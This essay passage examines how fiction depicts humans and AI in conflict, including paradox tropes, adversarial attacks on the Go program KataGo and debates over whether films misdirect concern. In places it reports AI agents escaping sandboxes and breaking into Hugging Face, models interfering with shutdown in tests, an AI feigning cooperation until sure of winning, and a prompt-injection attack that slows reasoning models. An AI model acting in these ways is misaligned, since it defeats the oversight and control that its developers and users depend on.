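One commenter on his post defended the weak point, arguing that an AI that rewrites itself to pursue a goal better would try to give each new version the same goal, including any odd exceptions. If the first version collects paperclips unless somebody emails it a photo of an octopus juggling, the last version should stop for the same photo, and Hunt could learn from the old code what to send. Another commenter replied that an AI might not value that part of its behaviour and could lose it while changing itself. An AI could conceivably be designed so that the exception survives, but current training methods don't guarantee this. The weak point is therefore plausible only if the Entity's makers had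 solved a difficult safety problem, and they evidently weren't that careful, since an early version destroyed the submarine carrying it.

In *Transcendence* (2014), the AI makes fewer foolish mistakes, but people still win. A dying scientist's wife uploads his mind to a computer, and it becomes powerful enough to dominate the world. It dies only because she persuades it to accept a virus designed to destroy it. Seth Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, points out that the upload is therefore in complete control of the outcome, even though it is weaker than the AIs that many commentators expect. He warns that people may never have the opportunity to shut down a real AI. Vice calls the virus a folly, because people derive it from the upload's source code and such an intelligence would have rearranged its programming long before.

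*The Colossus of Northern California*, a 2014 review in Locus, places *Transcendence* in an older tradition of stories about disembodied brains. These stories move towards the death of the menacing brain, which the review calls their "necessary conclusion". Some contradict their premises by revealing at the last minute that the cold, inhuman mind has kept some of its human warmth.

### Stories in which the machine wins

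Some writers do let the machine win. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses both countries' missiles to make people obey. The scientists secretly try to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, the kind of plan that would succeed in most thrillers. Colossus knows, and detonates two missiles in their silos as punishment.

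In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military computer called AM kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive and tortures for 109 years because it hates humanity. In *The Matrix* (1999), people lost a war against machines long before the film starts, and the machines now grow them as a source of power.

These stories show that people don't always win in fiction, but they still follow many of the rules of a good story. Colossus leaves its opponents alive and explains its intentions to them. AM needs its five victims, who also give Ellison's story its characters. In *The Matrix*, humanity's defeat sets up a new rebellion with a new hero, and the original trilogy ends in a truce.

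Extinction without warning is harder to find in fiction. Bostrom names the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) as exceptions to fiction's bias towards happy endings. Both are about nuclear war, and their characters know what is coming. Shute's Australians wait months for the fallout, so they have time to fall in love and plant gardens.

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) comes closer. Engineers connect all the computers in the universe and ask the resulting machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now, and lightning kills the man who reaches for the switch. There is no struggle, and the whole story fits on one typewritten page, as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* notes. A sudden defeat can make a good story, but it would be hard to stretch into a film.

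Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, an AI that escapes and releases a virus, also doesn't show a fair fight between humans and AI. But they wrote it to illustrate their case, and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls it a "sci-fi parable".

Only content analysis, which sorts many works by stated rules and counts them, can show how common such endings are.

### Fear of a villain who loses

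A film can alarm people about AI without ending in human defeat. Joe Biden watched *Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David while he was president and, according to an aide, became more worried about AI, even though the film's heroes get the key and survive to use it in the sequel. This is only one anecdote, and Biden was already hearing about AI from his advisers.

Drawing on research into how people perceive risk, Baum writes that people often underestimate dangers that have never occurred because they struggle to imagine them. Once they can imagine such a danger, they often overestimate it because they fear the unfamiliar. On this view, even a silly film about AI could raise concern, perhaps too much.

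This objection works against the claim that films make people complacent about AI in general, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that films make human defeat look unlikely. A viewer who expects an AI to attack and a small team to stop it in the last few seconds may be worried and still see little need to prevent anyone from building the AI.

### Real AI might be beatable too

The fair-fight argument assumes that a real hostile AI would be much harder to defeat than a fictional one. If a real one were just as easy to defeat, human victories in films would not understate the danger.

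IBM's *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films* argues that real safeguards for today's AI could prevent many of Hollywood's AI rebellions. But IBM sells tools for managing AI, and safeguards that work on today's models may not control a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of the sandboxes meant to contain them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang goes further than IBM. He told National Geographic that he doesn't find it at all plausible that machines could become intelligent enough to wipe out humanity.

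In the same article Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who is worried about the technology, predicts that machine intelligence will keep developing unevenly and may never cross a clear threshold into human-like intelligence. An AI could therefore be brilliant at hacking but poor at judging people, and lose for reasons that would look like lazy writing in a script. But this unevenness is little comfort if the AI is strong in the areas that decide a conflict.

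Films also exaggerate what AI can do. In 2024 the novelist John Scalzi complained in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI* that films had led people to expect much cleverer machines than they had. AI has improved a great deal since then, but his complaint shows that whether a fictional AI is "handicapped" depends on what it is compared with. The Entity is weak for a superintelligence, but it would have been far more capable than any system that existed when the film came out.

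History has examples of a small force beating a much larger one. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small expedition by choosing when to act, using terror and allying with peoples the Aztecs had subjugated. A superintelligence, it argues, would have a much larger advantage in foresight and planning than Cortés had. But Cortés nearly lost everything when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, and a smallpox epidemic then helped him win. His example shows that an outnumbered side can win, but not that it probably will.

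People would also have to keep winning. As Barrat says in the passage that Vice quotes, humans "have to lose just once" for the consequences to be catastrophic. If people had a 95% chance of winning each of twenty independent conflicts, they would have about a 36% chance of winning them all. The conflicts wouldn't be independent, because people could learn from the early ones and improve their defences, although the AIs would probably be improving too.

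Victories over early AIs could also be misleading. A weak or reckless AI might attack too soon and lose, while one capable of winning would have a reason to cooperate until it was sure of success. The first conflicts would then mostly be ones people could win, so even a long run of victories would be weak evidence that they could defeat an AI that had waited.

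## How stories let humans beat the machine: paradox, creativity and emotion

A writer who needs people to defeat a stronger and faster machine usually gives them something the machine lacks. In older stories this is often a tolerance for contradiction, so a character can disable a computer by telling it a paradox. In others it is imagination or love. If real AI had any of these weaknesses, people could exploit them against a hostile superintelligence.

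### Paradox

Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" (1941) is one of the earliest stories in which a human defeats a machine with a paradox. A manufacturing fault gives a robot called Herbie the power to read minds. Asimov's robots must never harm a human being, and Herbie knows that the truth hurts people's feelings, so it tells them what they want to hear. It assures Susan Calvin, who studies robot psychology, that a colleague loves her. When she discovers that he doesn't, she tells Herbie that two other colleagues will be hurt if it withholds an answer they want, but humiliated if they get it from a robot. She repeats this until Herbie breaks down.

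*Star Trek* used the device twice in the autumn of 1967. In "The Changeling", a space probe called Nomad has killed four billion people because its mission is to destroy whatever is imperfect. It has also mistaken Captain Kirk for its creator. Kirk points out that Nomad made this error, failed to notice it, and should therefore have destroyed itself. The probe blows up shortly afterwards. Five weeks later, in "I, Mudd", the crew are prisoners of more than 200,000 androids who depend on a single coordinator, Norman. Kirk tells Norman that everything the conman Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then says, "I am lying." Norman burns out, and all the other androids stop.

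Norman is the only one of these machines that faces a logical paradox. Herbie faces a dilemma in which every choice breaks a rule, and Kirk gives Nomad a valid argument with an unwelcome conclusion.

Mudd's remark is a form of the liar paradox, which is more than two thousand years old. A cleaner version is "This sentence is false." Suppose the sentence is true. Then things are as it describes, so it is false. Suppose instead that it is false. Then things are not as it describes, so it is true. Each assumption leads to its opposite. If 1 stands for true, 0 for false and *v* for the value of the sentence, the sentence requires

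*v* = 1 − *v*,

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this. (One half does, and fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, accepts that answer.) Kirk's part of the trick is unnecessary. Norman could conclude that Kirk is wrong and that Mudd sometimes tells the truth.

The device depends on the belief that a machine is made of logic and can't work once logic fails, whereas a person can ignore the problem and carry on. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a serious argument of a similar kind in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Thirty years earlier, Kurt Gödel had constructed a relative of the liar sentence, roughly "this sentence is not provable", and shown that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can't prove its own version of the sentence, even though it is true. Lucas argued that people can see that it is true, so people are not machines. C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas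 cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently agree with it, but that doesn't make Lucas a machine. A computer that fails to prove one sentence can also still do its other work.

A contradiction does cause trouble in classical logic, but it doesn't make a computer start smoking. For example, a program's stored facts might include both "the crew are prisoners" and "the crew are not prisoners".

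1. From "the crew are prisoners", the program can infer "the crew are prisoners or the moon is made of cheese", since an "or" statement needs only one true part.
2. "The crew are not prisoners" rules out the first part of that statement.
3. The moon is therefore made of cheese.

The same steps prove any statement, a result logicians call the principle of explosion. The program's conclusions become worthless, including those about whether to release the crew, but the computer is unharmed. Norman would also have to make the mistake of accepting Mudd's sentence as fact, when hearing it establishes only that Mudd said it. Real databases often contain contradictions, such as two birthdays for one customer, and logicians have designed "paraconsistent" logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything.

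A program could instead get stuck, switching the liar sentence between true and false forever. This idea has some basis in old hardware, since a mechanical calculator told to divide by zero could go on subtracting until someone stopped it. On a modern computer, a timer interrupts the running program many times a second and returns control to the operating system, which can let other programs run or shut down the stuck one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, but a designer can set a time limit without knowing the answer.

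A language model doesn't get stuck on the liar paradox. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it never has to determine whether a sentence is true before producing the next token. Its training data also includes many discussions of the paradox, so a current chatbot given Mudd's line will briefly explain self-reference.

Puzzles can still slow down "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *OverThink*, Abhinav Kumar and colleagues (2025) hid irrelevant puzzles in web pages that the models had to consult. The models worked on the puzzles as well as the user's question, which made them up to 46 times slower on one set of questions, but they generally still gave the right answer.

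*Doctor Who* came close to this in "The Green Death" (1973), in which a computer called BOSS runs a chemical company and plans to enslave the human race. Doctor Who Guide's *Episode One*, a scene-by-scene summary of the serial, describes how the Doctor asks BOSS whether it would believe him if the next thing he said were true but the last thing he said were a lie. BOSS becomes confused and its tape reels spin wildly. The Doctor runs, but he meets the company's director, Stevens, and two guards. The riddle has gained him only a few moments, and BOSS is working normally again by the time they have strapped him into a brainwashing chair.

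### Creativity and unpredictability

The belief that machines can't create is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Writers used this limitation to let human characters beat machines, since someone who breaks the rules can surprise a machine that can only follow them.

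In Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), a computer called Alpha 60 governs a city where it has outlawed emotion and removes words from the dictionary. It interrogates a secret agent, Lemmy Caution, who answers one of its questions with "poetry". He then gives it a riddle and warns that solving it would make the computer his equal and so destroy it. Alpha 60 breaks down, and the people who depended on it stagger along the corridors. (Caution also has a gun, and uses it.)

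*The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) is sillier and more technically astute. A phone assistant called PAL sends robots to round up humanity. The robots malfunction because they can't decide whether the Mitchells' pug is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread. Katie Mitchell, a teenager who makes eccentric home movies starring the pug, uses this flaw to help save the world.

Eruditorum Press' *The Masters of the Earth (The Green Death)* quotes BOSS as saying that "the secret of human creativity is inefficiency", because people make illogical guesses that turn out better than logic. The essay calls this magical thinking. It suggests that the writers were so anxious for people to be better than computers that they turned a human weakness into a superpower without explaining how it worked.

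The history of AI offers one good example in the writers' favour. In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost a five-game match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo 4–1, but he won the fourth game with an unexpected move, the 78th, after which AlphaGo played badly. The most famous surprise of the match, however, was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. The program estimated that a human would play it about one time in ten thousand, and commentators first took it for a mistake.

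By 2026 AI was making discoveries that specialists had sought for years. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had gone through and understood the proof.

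A logical machine should be good at checking proofs, because each step either follows or doesn't. But finding a proof means choosing a promising idea from an endless supply of valid but useless steps, which mathematicians have always regarded as the creative part of their work. This weakens one possible defense of the device, that proofs are exactly what a logical machine should be good at.

Results from tests of everyday creativity are more mixed. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people at naming ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. The best model scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average score than every model. The models were already old when the study appeared, and naming unrelated nouns is a narrow test of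 creativity.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories. Readers judged the stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but those stories were also more alike. A crowd may therefore still produce a wider range of ideas than many copies of one model. That would help somewhat against an AI, since even a very inventive one could overlook something that one person in a million would try.

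Being unpredictable is different from being creative, and much easier. If a player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each move by rolling a die, no opponent, however intelligent, can predict the moves or do better than break even in the long run. But the player can't do better than break even either, and in most conflicts random behaviour is bad play. A chess program, for example, can exploit a beginner's bizarre move without having foreseen it.

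People are also bad at behaving randomly. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played a guessing game in which the human player tried to be unpredictable. It had far less memory than a modern greeting card, but by looking for patterns in the player's earlier choices it won a little over half of nearly ten thousand rounds, enough to show that the choices weren't random.

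### Emotion and love

Love has been part of robot fiction since *R.U.R.* At the end of Čapek's play, the last man alive finds two robots who are each willing to die for the other, and he sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Love makes these robots more human, but later writers more often used it to defeat machines. At the end of *Alphaville*, Caution drives a woman out of the city, but she escapes it for good only when she manages to say "I love you". In *The Matrix*, the dead hero revives and can stop bullets after a woman tells him that she loves him and kisses him.

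The film *I, Robot* (2004) makes the most explicit case for feeling as a better guide than calculation. Its detective hates robots because one rescued him from a sinking car and left a twelve-year-old girl in another. The robot had calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. He insists that a human would have known to save the girl.

The belief behind such scenes is partly right. People do take risks for those they love that self-interest wouldn't justify, and an army of people who care about each other can be hard to break. But a machine can understand feelings without having them. A doctor can recognise a heart attack without having had one, and language models have learned from an enormous amount of what people write when they are in love, lonely or afraid.

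In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can use such knowledge. They had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as they were.

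Persuasion needn't involve emotion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring the message to the individual added little, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Thomas Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, was about as good at talking people into a conspiracy theory as out of one.

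Studies of attachment suggest that human emotion can also be a weakness. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Establishing Interpersonal Closeness in Emotionally Engaging Interactions* (2026), Tobias Kleinert and colleagues had 492 people exchange answers to personal questions with an online partner. When the topics were emotional, participants felt closer to a language model than to a real person, as long as they believed the model was human. Telling them it was an AI reduced the closeness, so people have some protection only when they know they are talking to an AI.

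Many people become attached to a machine even when they know it is one. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye to companion apps. In 37% of them, the app replied manipulatively, for example by appealing to guilt or hinting that the user would miss out. In follow-up experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, largely out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

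In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then restored access for paying customers within days because so many users protested. Some of them described losing a friend. The protests required no planning by GPT-4o, but a system that tried to avoid being shut down would benefit from users' attachment to it.

In a few films, human emotion helps the machine. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a young programmer falls for a robot called Ava and helps her escape from the laboratory, but she leaves him locked inside. In the *Doctor Who* serial "The Green Death", emotion works both for and against the machine. Stevens wrecks the computer BOSS after the Doctor uses a crystal to free him from its mental control, but he cries while he does it because BOSS was his only friend.

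### Capable systems and odd inputs

The joke about the Mitchells' pug reflects a real problem. Since 2013 researchers have known that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program label it as something else entirely. Such failures seem to persist in more capable systems, though for years it was reasonable to hope they would disappear. The best evidence comes from the board game Go, in which two players place black and white stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

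Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could look up KataGo's responses but couldn't see its internal workings. Their first attacker tricked a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. After they blocked this trick, the attacker lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games, and they trained another.

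The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revised this only one move before it lost the ring. More search time helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

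The attacker was so bad at Go that human amateurs beat it easily, but it had learned to exploit one weakness that top professionals had never found. An expert player on the team studied its games, then used the trick without a computer's help and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

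KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. These were KataGo's continuing training on such positions, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a new program built around a vision transformer. They chose this different type of neural network in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence.

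| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Captures a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Captures a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Captures a ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Captures a ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
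| Vision transformer | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did stop the attacks that the programs had already faced, and they made new ones harder to find. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work from the research group FAR.AI, adds that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions. But all three defended programs still lost to new attacks that, as Tseng and colleagues note, a human player could easily have countered.

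Stories in which a mighty machine has an absurd blind spot are therefore more realistic than they seem, but they are much less realistic about how people find it. Wang and colleagues needed another AI, a large amount of computing power and a copy of KataGo that would play as often as they liked without learning from its defeats. Film heroes usually get one attempt, against an opponent that can change. Developers would come closest to the researchers' conditions by keeping a copy of a dangerous system and looking for its weaknesses before releasing it.

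Blind spots can also make AI more dangerous. People are less likely to be defeated if they find one in a hostile system, but a criminal could use one to make an otherwise obedient system do harm, and a hostile AI could use one against the AI systems that people rely on for defence. Briefly confusing a machine helps only if somebody can then switch it off, and in tests some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

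The computer in *WarGames* (1983) calls off a nuclear attack because it learns that nobody can win, not because a paradox breaks it. A teenager hacks into the American military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer prepares to launch real missiles to win it. He stops it by getting it to play noughts and crosses against itself. As it plays faster and faster, lights flash and the room goes dark, which makes it look as if it is breaking down like the computers Kirk argues with, but it is still working. It finds that noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both sides play well, then tests every plan for nuclear war in the same way and finds that none has a winner.

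This machine stops because it has correctly learned that it can't win the war, and its goal was to win rather than to kill. Nobody outwits it. Noughts and crosses has only 255,168 possible games, so a computer can check them all almost instantly, but no computer could check every way a war might go. The ending also depends on the war being impossible to win, since a computer that found a winning plan by the same method would have had no reason to stop.

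## The case that fiction misdirects attention rather than exaggerating or minimising

People who think fiction exaggerates the danger of AI and those who think it plays the danger down are mostly arguing about the same event, a fight between humans and machines. A third group thinks this is the wrong event to argue about. Someone could accurately judge how likely a robot rebellion is, and how likely humans are to lose, and still never consider a computer that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits or a company that slowly becomes more powerful than any government.

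### A story follows one path

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the best-known version of this argument. Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. None of them claimed that the stories were true, but he objected to using them even as a starting point.

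A storyteller has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to many. To show why, Yudkowsky wrote a scene in which a hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. The result is almost immediately unreadable. He points out that an author can't write "I don't know", even though the characters can be ignorant.

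A thousand stories by different writers form a distribution of sorts, but it reflects what writers choose to hold an audience. Weather forecasters can get a probability by running a model many times and counting the runs in which it rains, because those runs start from measurements of the real atmosphere. Westfahl (2009), in *Pitfalls of Prophecy*, notes that science-fiction writers repeatedly deny trying to predict the future.

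Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat films as history rather than prophecy. Nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films, he says, hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet was due to attack. But viewers do ask "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if citing the fall of an Italian city-state.

Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same. During an argument about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who was the most technologically advanced person in it but still not very impressive. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that the character didn't exist, and that Vinge could have made him as clever or as dull as the plot required.

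### The hundred-bit question

In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in capsules while their minds live in a simulation. Yudkowsky says that anyone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will do this has jumped to "a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth discussing.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the possibilities in half. Twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. A hundred can pick out one from

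2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰.

After 98 yes-or-no answers, only four possibilities remain, and two more answers identify the right one. Nearly all the answers are therefore needed just to narrow the list to four. People who start by asking whether the future will look like *The Matrix* have skipped that narrowing and are arguing over the last two answers.

Yudkowsky doesn't derive the figure of 100 bits, and something like it is plausible only for the exact plot of *The Matrix*. Singling out an event of probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a 1-in-8 chance takes three. Someone who mentions the film may only mean that machines could end up in charge of people. If that possibility has a 5% chance, singling it out takes a little over four bits, so little evidence is needed to justify raising it.

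The film can still distort the discussion that follows. Yudkowsky argues that it brings to mind robot armies and the question of who would win, so people forget to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people build the first ones. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like Spielberg's *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether a government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if there were no other way to balance a budget.

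### Why correcting for known distortions is not enough

A careful viewer might try to list the ways in which fiction differs from reality and allow for each of them. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson publicised such a list, which the physicist and science-fiction writer John Cramer had drawn up in 1990:

- A technology that is too powerful spoils the suspense.
- Readers need a future they can recognise, so writers mostly extend existing trends and include few radical changes.
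- A story follows a small group of people, while a real technological revolution has thousands of key players.
- Characters can't be much more intelligent than their author.

In *Biases Of Fiction*, Hanson later drew on a guide for novelists to describe further differences between fiction and life. He writes that fictional people have simpler motives than real people and fight more openly, and that their plans decide events that in life would depend more on chance or large social forces.

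Yudkowsky cites Hanson's 2006 list but thinks that correcting for such distortions isn't enough. A viewer who imagines a cleverer Skynet and a resistance of more realistic size has improved the Skynet scenario but still hasn't considered any other. Dividing each future's share of stories by its story value has the same limitation, because a future that appears in no stories still gets zero. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowed stories is that people stop using their own imaginations.

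### Machines that stand for people

Scholars of science fiction have reached a similar conclusion by asking what purpose the machines in films serve. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that writers start with the wish to tell a dramatic story and then invent whatever AI the drama needs. Ava in *Ex Machina* has a human face because the plot requires a man to fall in love with her, and Hermann thinks we learn more from the film about sexism than about robots. She also cites a reading in which HAL represents organisations that can't admit their own flaws and blame human error instead.

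A viewer who takes Ava literally will worry about a robot that manipulates people for its own purposes. Hermann would rather they worried about unseen software that manipulates them for other people's commercial or political purposes. She lists the real risks as scoring (rating people by computer), nudging, discrimination, exploitation and surveillance. One of her examples is an Amazon recruitment tool that learned from past hiring to favour men for technical jobs.

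She objects when people who are supposed to be explaining science borrow robots from novels and films, though she doesn't want novelists and directors to be more accurate. In 2017, for example, the Guardian's series about science included a short film in which an actor plays a robot that becomes superintelligent, and the paper promoted it by asking how to stop a robot turning evil.

Some of Hermann's contrast between fiction and reality is now out of date. She quotes a 2018 House of Lords report, which regretted that films led people to picture AI as a humanoid robot or "a highly intelligent, disembodied voice" that could help with all sorts of tasks. Ordinary phone apps now provide such a voice. She also wrote that machines have no intentions, but OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal when they broke into Hugging Face, whether or not that counts as an intention.

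### What experts think is missing

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 researchers, in fields from computing to literature, for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asking in the summer of 2020 which stories about AI were missing. The interviewees thought the usual stories were too extreme, with AI either solving every problem or destroying jobs and perhaps humanity. One spoke of a "story crisis". Another said that AI does much of its good work in factories, farms and postal sorting, which storytellers seldom write about, and a third expected many of the true stories about AI to be boring.

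Most of the stories they wanted were about benefits. More than half talked about AI in art and other creative work, and many brought up health or the environment. Telling more stories about these quiet successes would make AI look safer. The stories they wanted about harm were mainly about injustice, such as facial recognition that leads the police to stop the communities they already stop most often.

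The interviews are weak evidence about fiction because Chubb and colleagues studied what experts believed about stories and didn't examine any stories. The interviewees also thought surveillance and lost privacy were among the public's most familiar ideas about AI, which is hard to reconcile with Hermann's worry that robots distract people from them. Some interviewees dismissed threats from AI for reasons that no longer hold. One scientist called the threats "absolute nonsense" because no system could do anything like what most humans can do, but AI has since proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

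### Comparing films with manifestos

For his blog series *Untold AI* (2018), the designer Christopher Noessel listed about 120 films, television series and single episodes, from *Metropolis* (1927) to releases of 2017. He asked what an audience might reasonably conclude about real AI from each one, and ended up with 35 "takeaways", such as "AI will seek to subjugate us". He then collected manifestos by groups concerned with the future of AI, reduced them to a single list of demands, and checked which demands matched a takeaway. He found matches for 22 demands and none for the other 27.

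| Area | Demands that match something on screen | Demands that match nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Freedom from bias; goals aligned with ours; a way to unplug the AI | A right to human review; understandable reasons; a statement of how certain the AI is |
| Society | A ban on autonomous weapons; privacy laws; no monopoly on intelligence | Help for upended job markets; shared benefits; fair criminal justice; liability law |
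| Oversight | A watch for malicious AI | Ways to evaluate risk; new measures of what AI can do |

Conversely, twelve of the 35 takeaways matched no concern in the manifestos. One of these, the idea that a machine will suddenly develop feelings or consciousness, was the tenth most common takeaway. About 74% of the AIs on screen were robots. Written fiction may have a similar problem. SFRA Review's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an essay mainly about recent short stories, calls the genre slow and even reluctant to reflect machine learning, the method behind most current AI.

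Noessel says his sorting is more craft than science. A demand counts as present if it matches even one takeaway, however rarely that takeaway appears. About ten of the 27 missing demands concern how to fund, organise or publicise research, so their absence doesn't hide a danger.

Other results depend on what counts as AI. In *Minority Report* (2002), the police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed and hide that the predictions sometimes conflict. Noessel leaves the film out because the predictions come from psychics, not a machine. Anyone who reads science fiction as metaphor, as Hermann does, could say the film is about fair criminal justice and the right to appeal, two of the subjects Noessel found missing.

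### Dependence, power and unfair decisions

Fiction partly covers three dangers that it is often said to overlook. One of them, gradual dependence, in which people rely on AI until they lose their skills and some of their humanity, ranked 19th among Noessel's takeaways. *WALL·E* (2008) shows it well, with spaceship passengers who have spent so long in floating chairs that they can barely walk. But the film's climax is a fight with an autopilot that refuses to take them home, whereas real people could become just as helpless without any machine opposing them.

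The subject doesn't seem to put critics off. Works with this takeaway had an average score of 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, while those in which a machine spontaneously comes to life averaged 42%. (Noessel gave every episode of *Black Mirror* the same high score, which may have helped.)

Concentrated power is more common on screen, where "Evil will use AI for Evil" was the second most frequent takeaway. But these stories have a villain with a plan, whereas a company could come to control much of an economy just by selling a product that everyone wants. One of Chubb and colleagues' interviewees expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

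Unfair automated decisions look like the hardest of the three to dramatise, since the victim deals with a form or a help line, but ITV's drama about the Post Office scandal shows it can be done. From 1999 the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, over shortfalls that didn't exist. The shortfalls appeared in Horizon, an ordinary accounting system with no AI in it. Journalists had reported on the scandal since 2009, and in 2019 a judge found that faults in the system could have caused the shortfalls. In January 2024, days after ITV broadcast the drama, the government promised a law to clear the victims.

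In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky argues that people react too strongly to invented events they have watched and too weakly to real events they have only read about, which may explain this delay. If so, the missing stories may matter as much as the misleading ones, and some of the missing ones are about events that really happened.

### Misdirected from what?

Saying that fiction misdirects attention requires a view of where attention should go, and the critics disagree about that. Yudkowsky wanted people to think less about robot armies and more about a superintelligence that could win without a fight. Hermann and many of the people Chubb and colleagues interviewed regard superintelligence as part of the distraction, as do critics who call warnings of extinction science fiction. Studying stories can't settle who is right, because that depends on what real AI will do.

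It is also unclear how much fiction diverts people's attention. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms. But that is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that some possibilities never occur to people, because asking people about a harm brings it to mind.

Even if fiction does misdirect people, the question of "too much or too little" comes back. Let *a* be the true probability of the danger that stories show, *m* the combined probability of the dangers they leave out, and *k* the factor by which audiences overestimate the first. Suppose that at most one of these dangers will happen, and that audiences never think about the missing ones. They then believe that the total danger is *ka*, when it is really *a* + *m*. They underestimate it whenever

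*k* < 1 + *m*/*a*.

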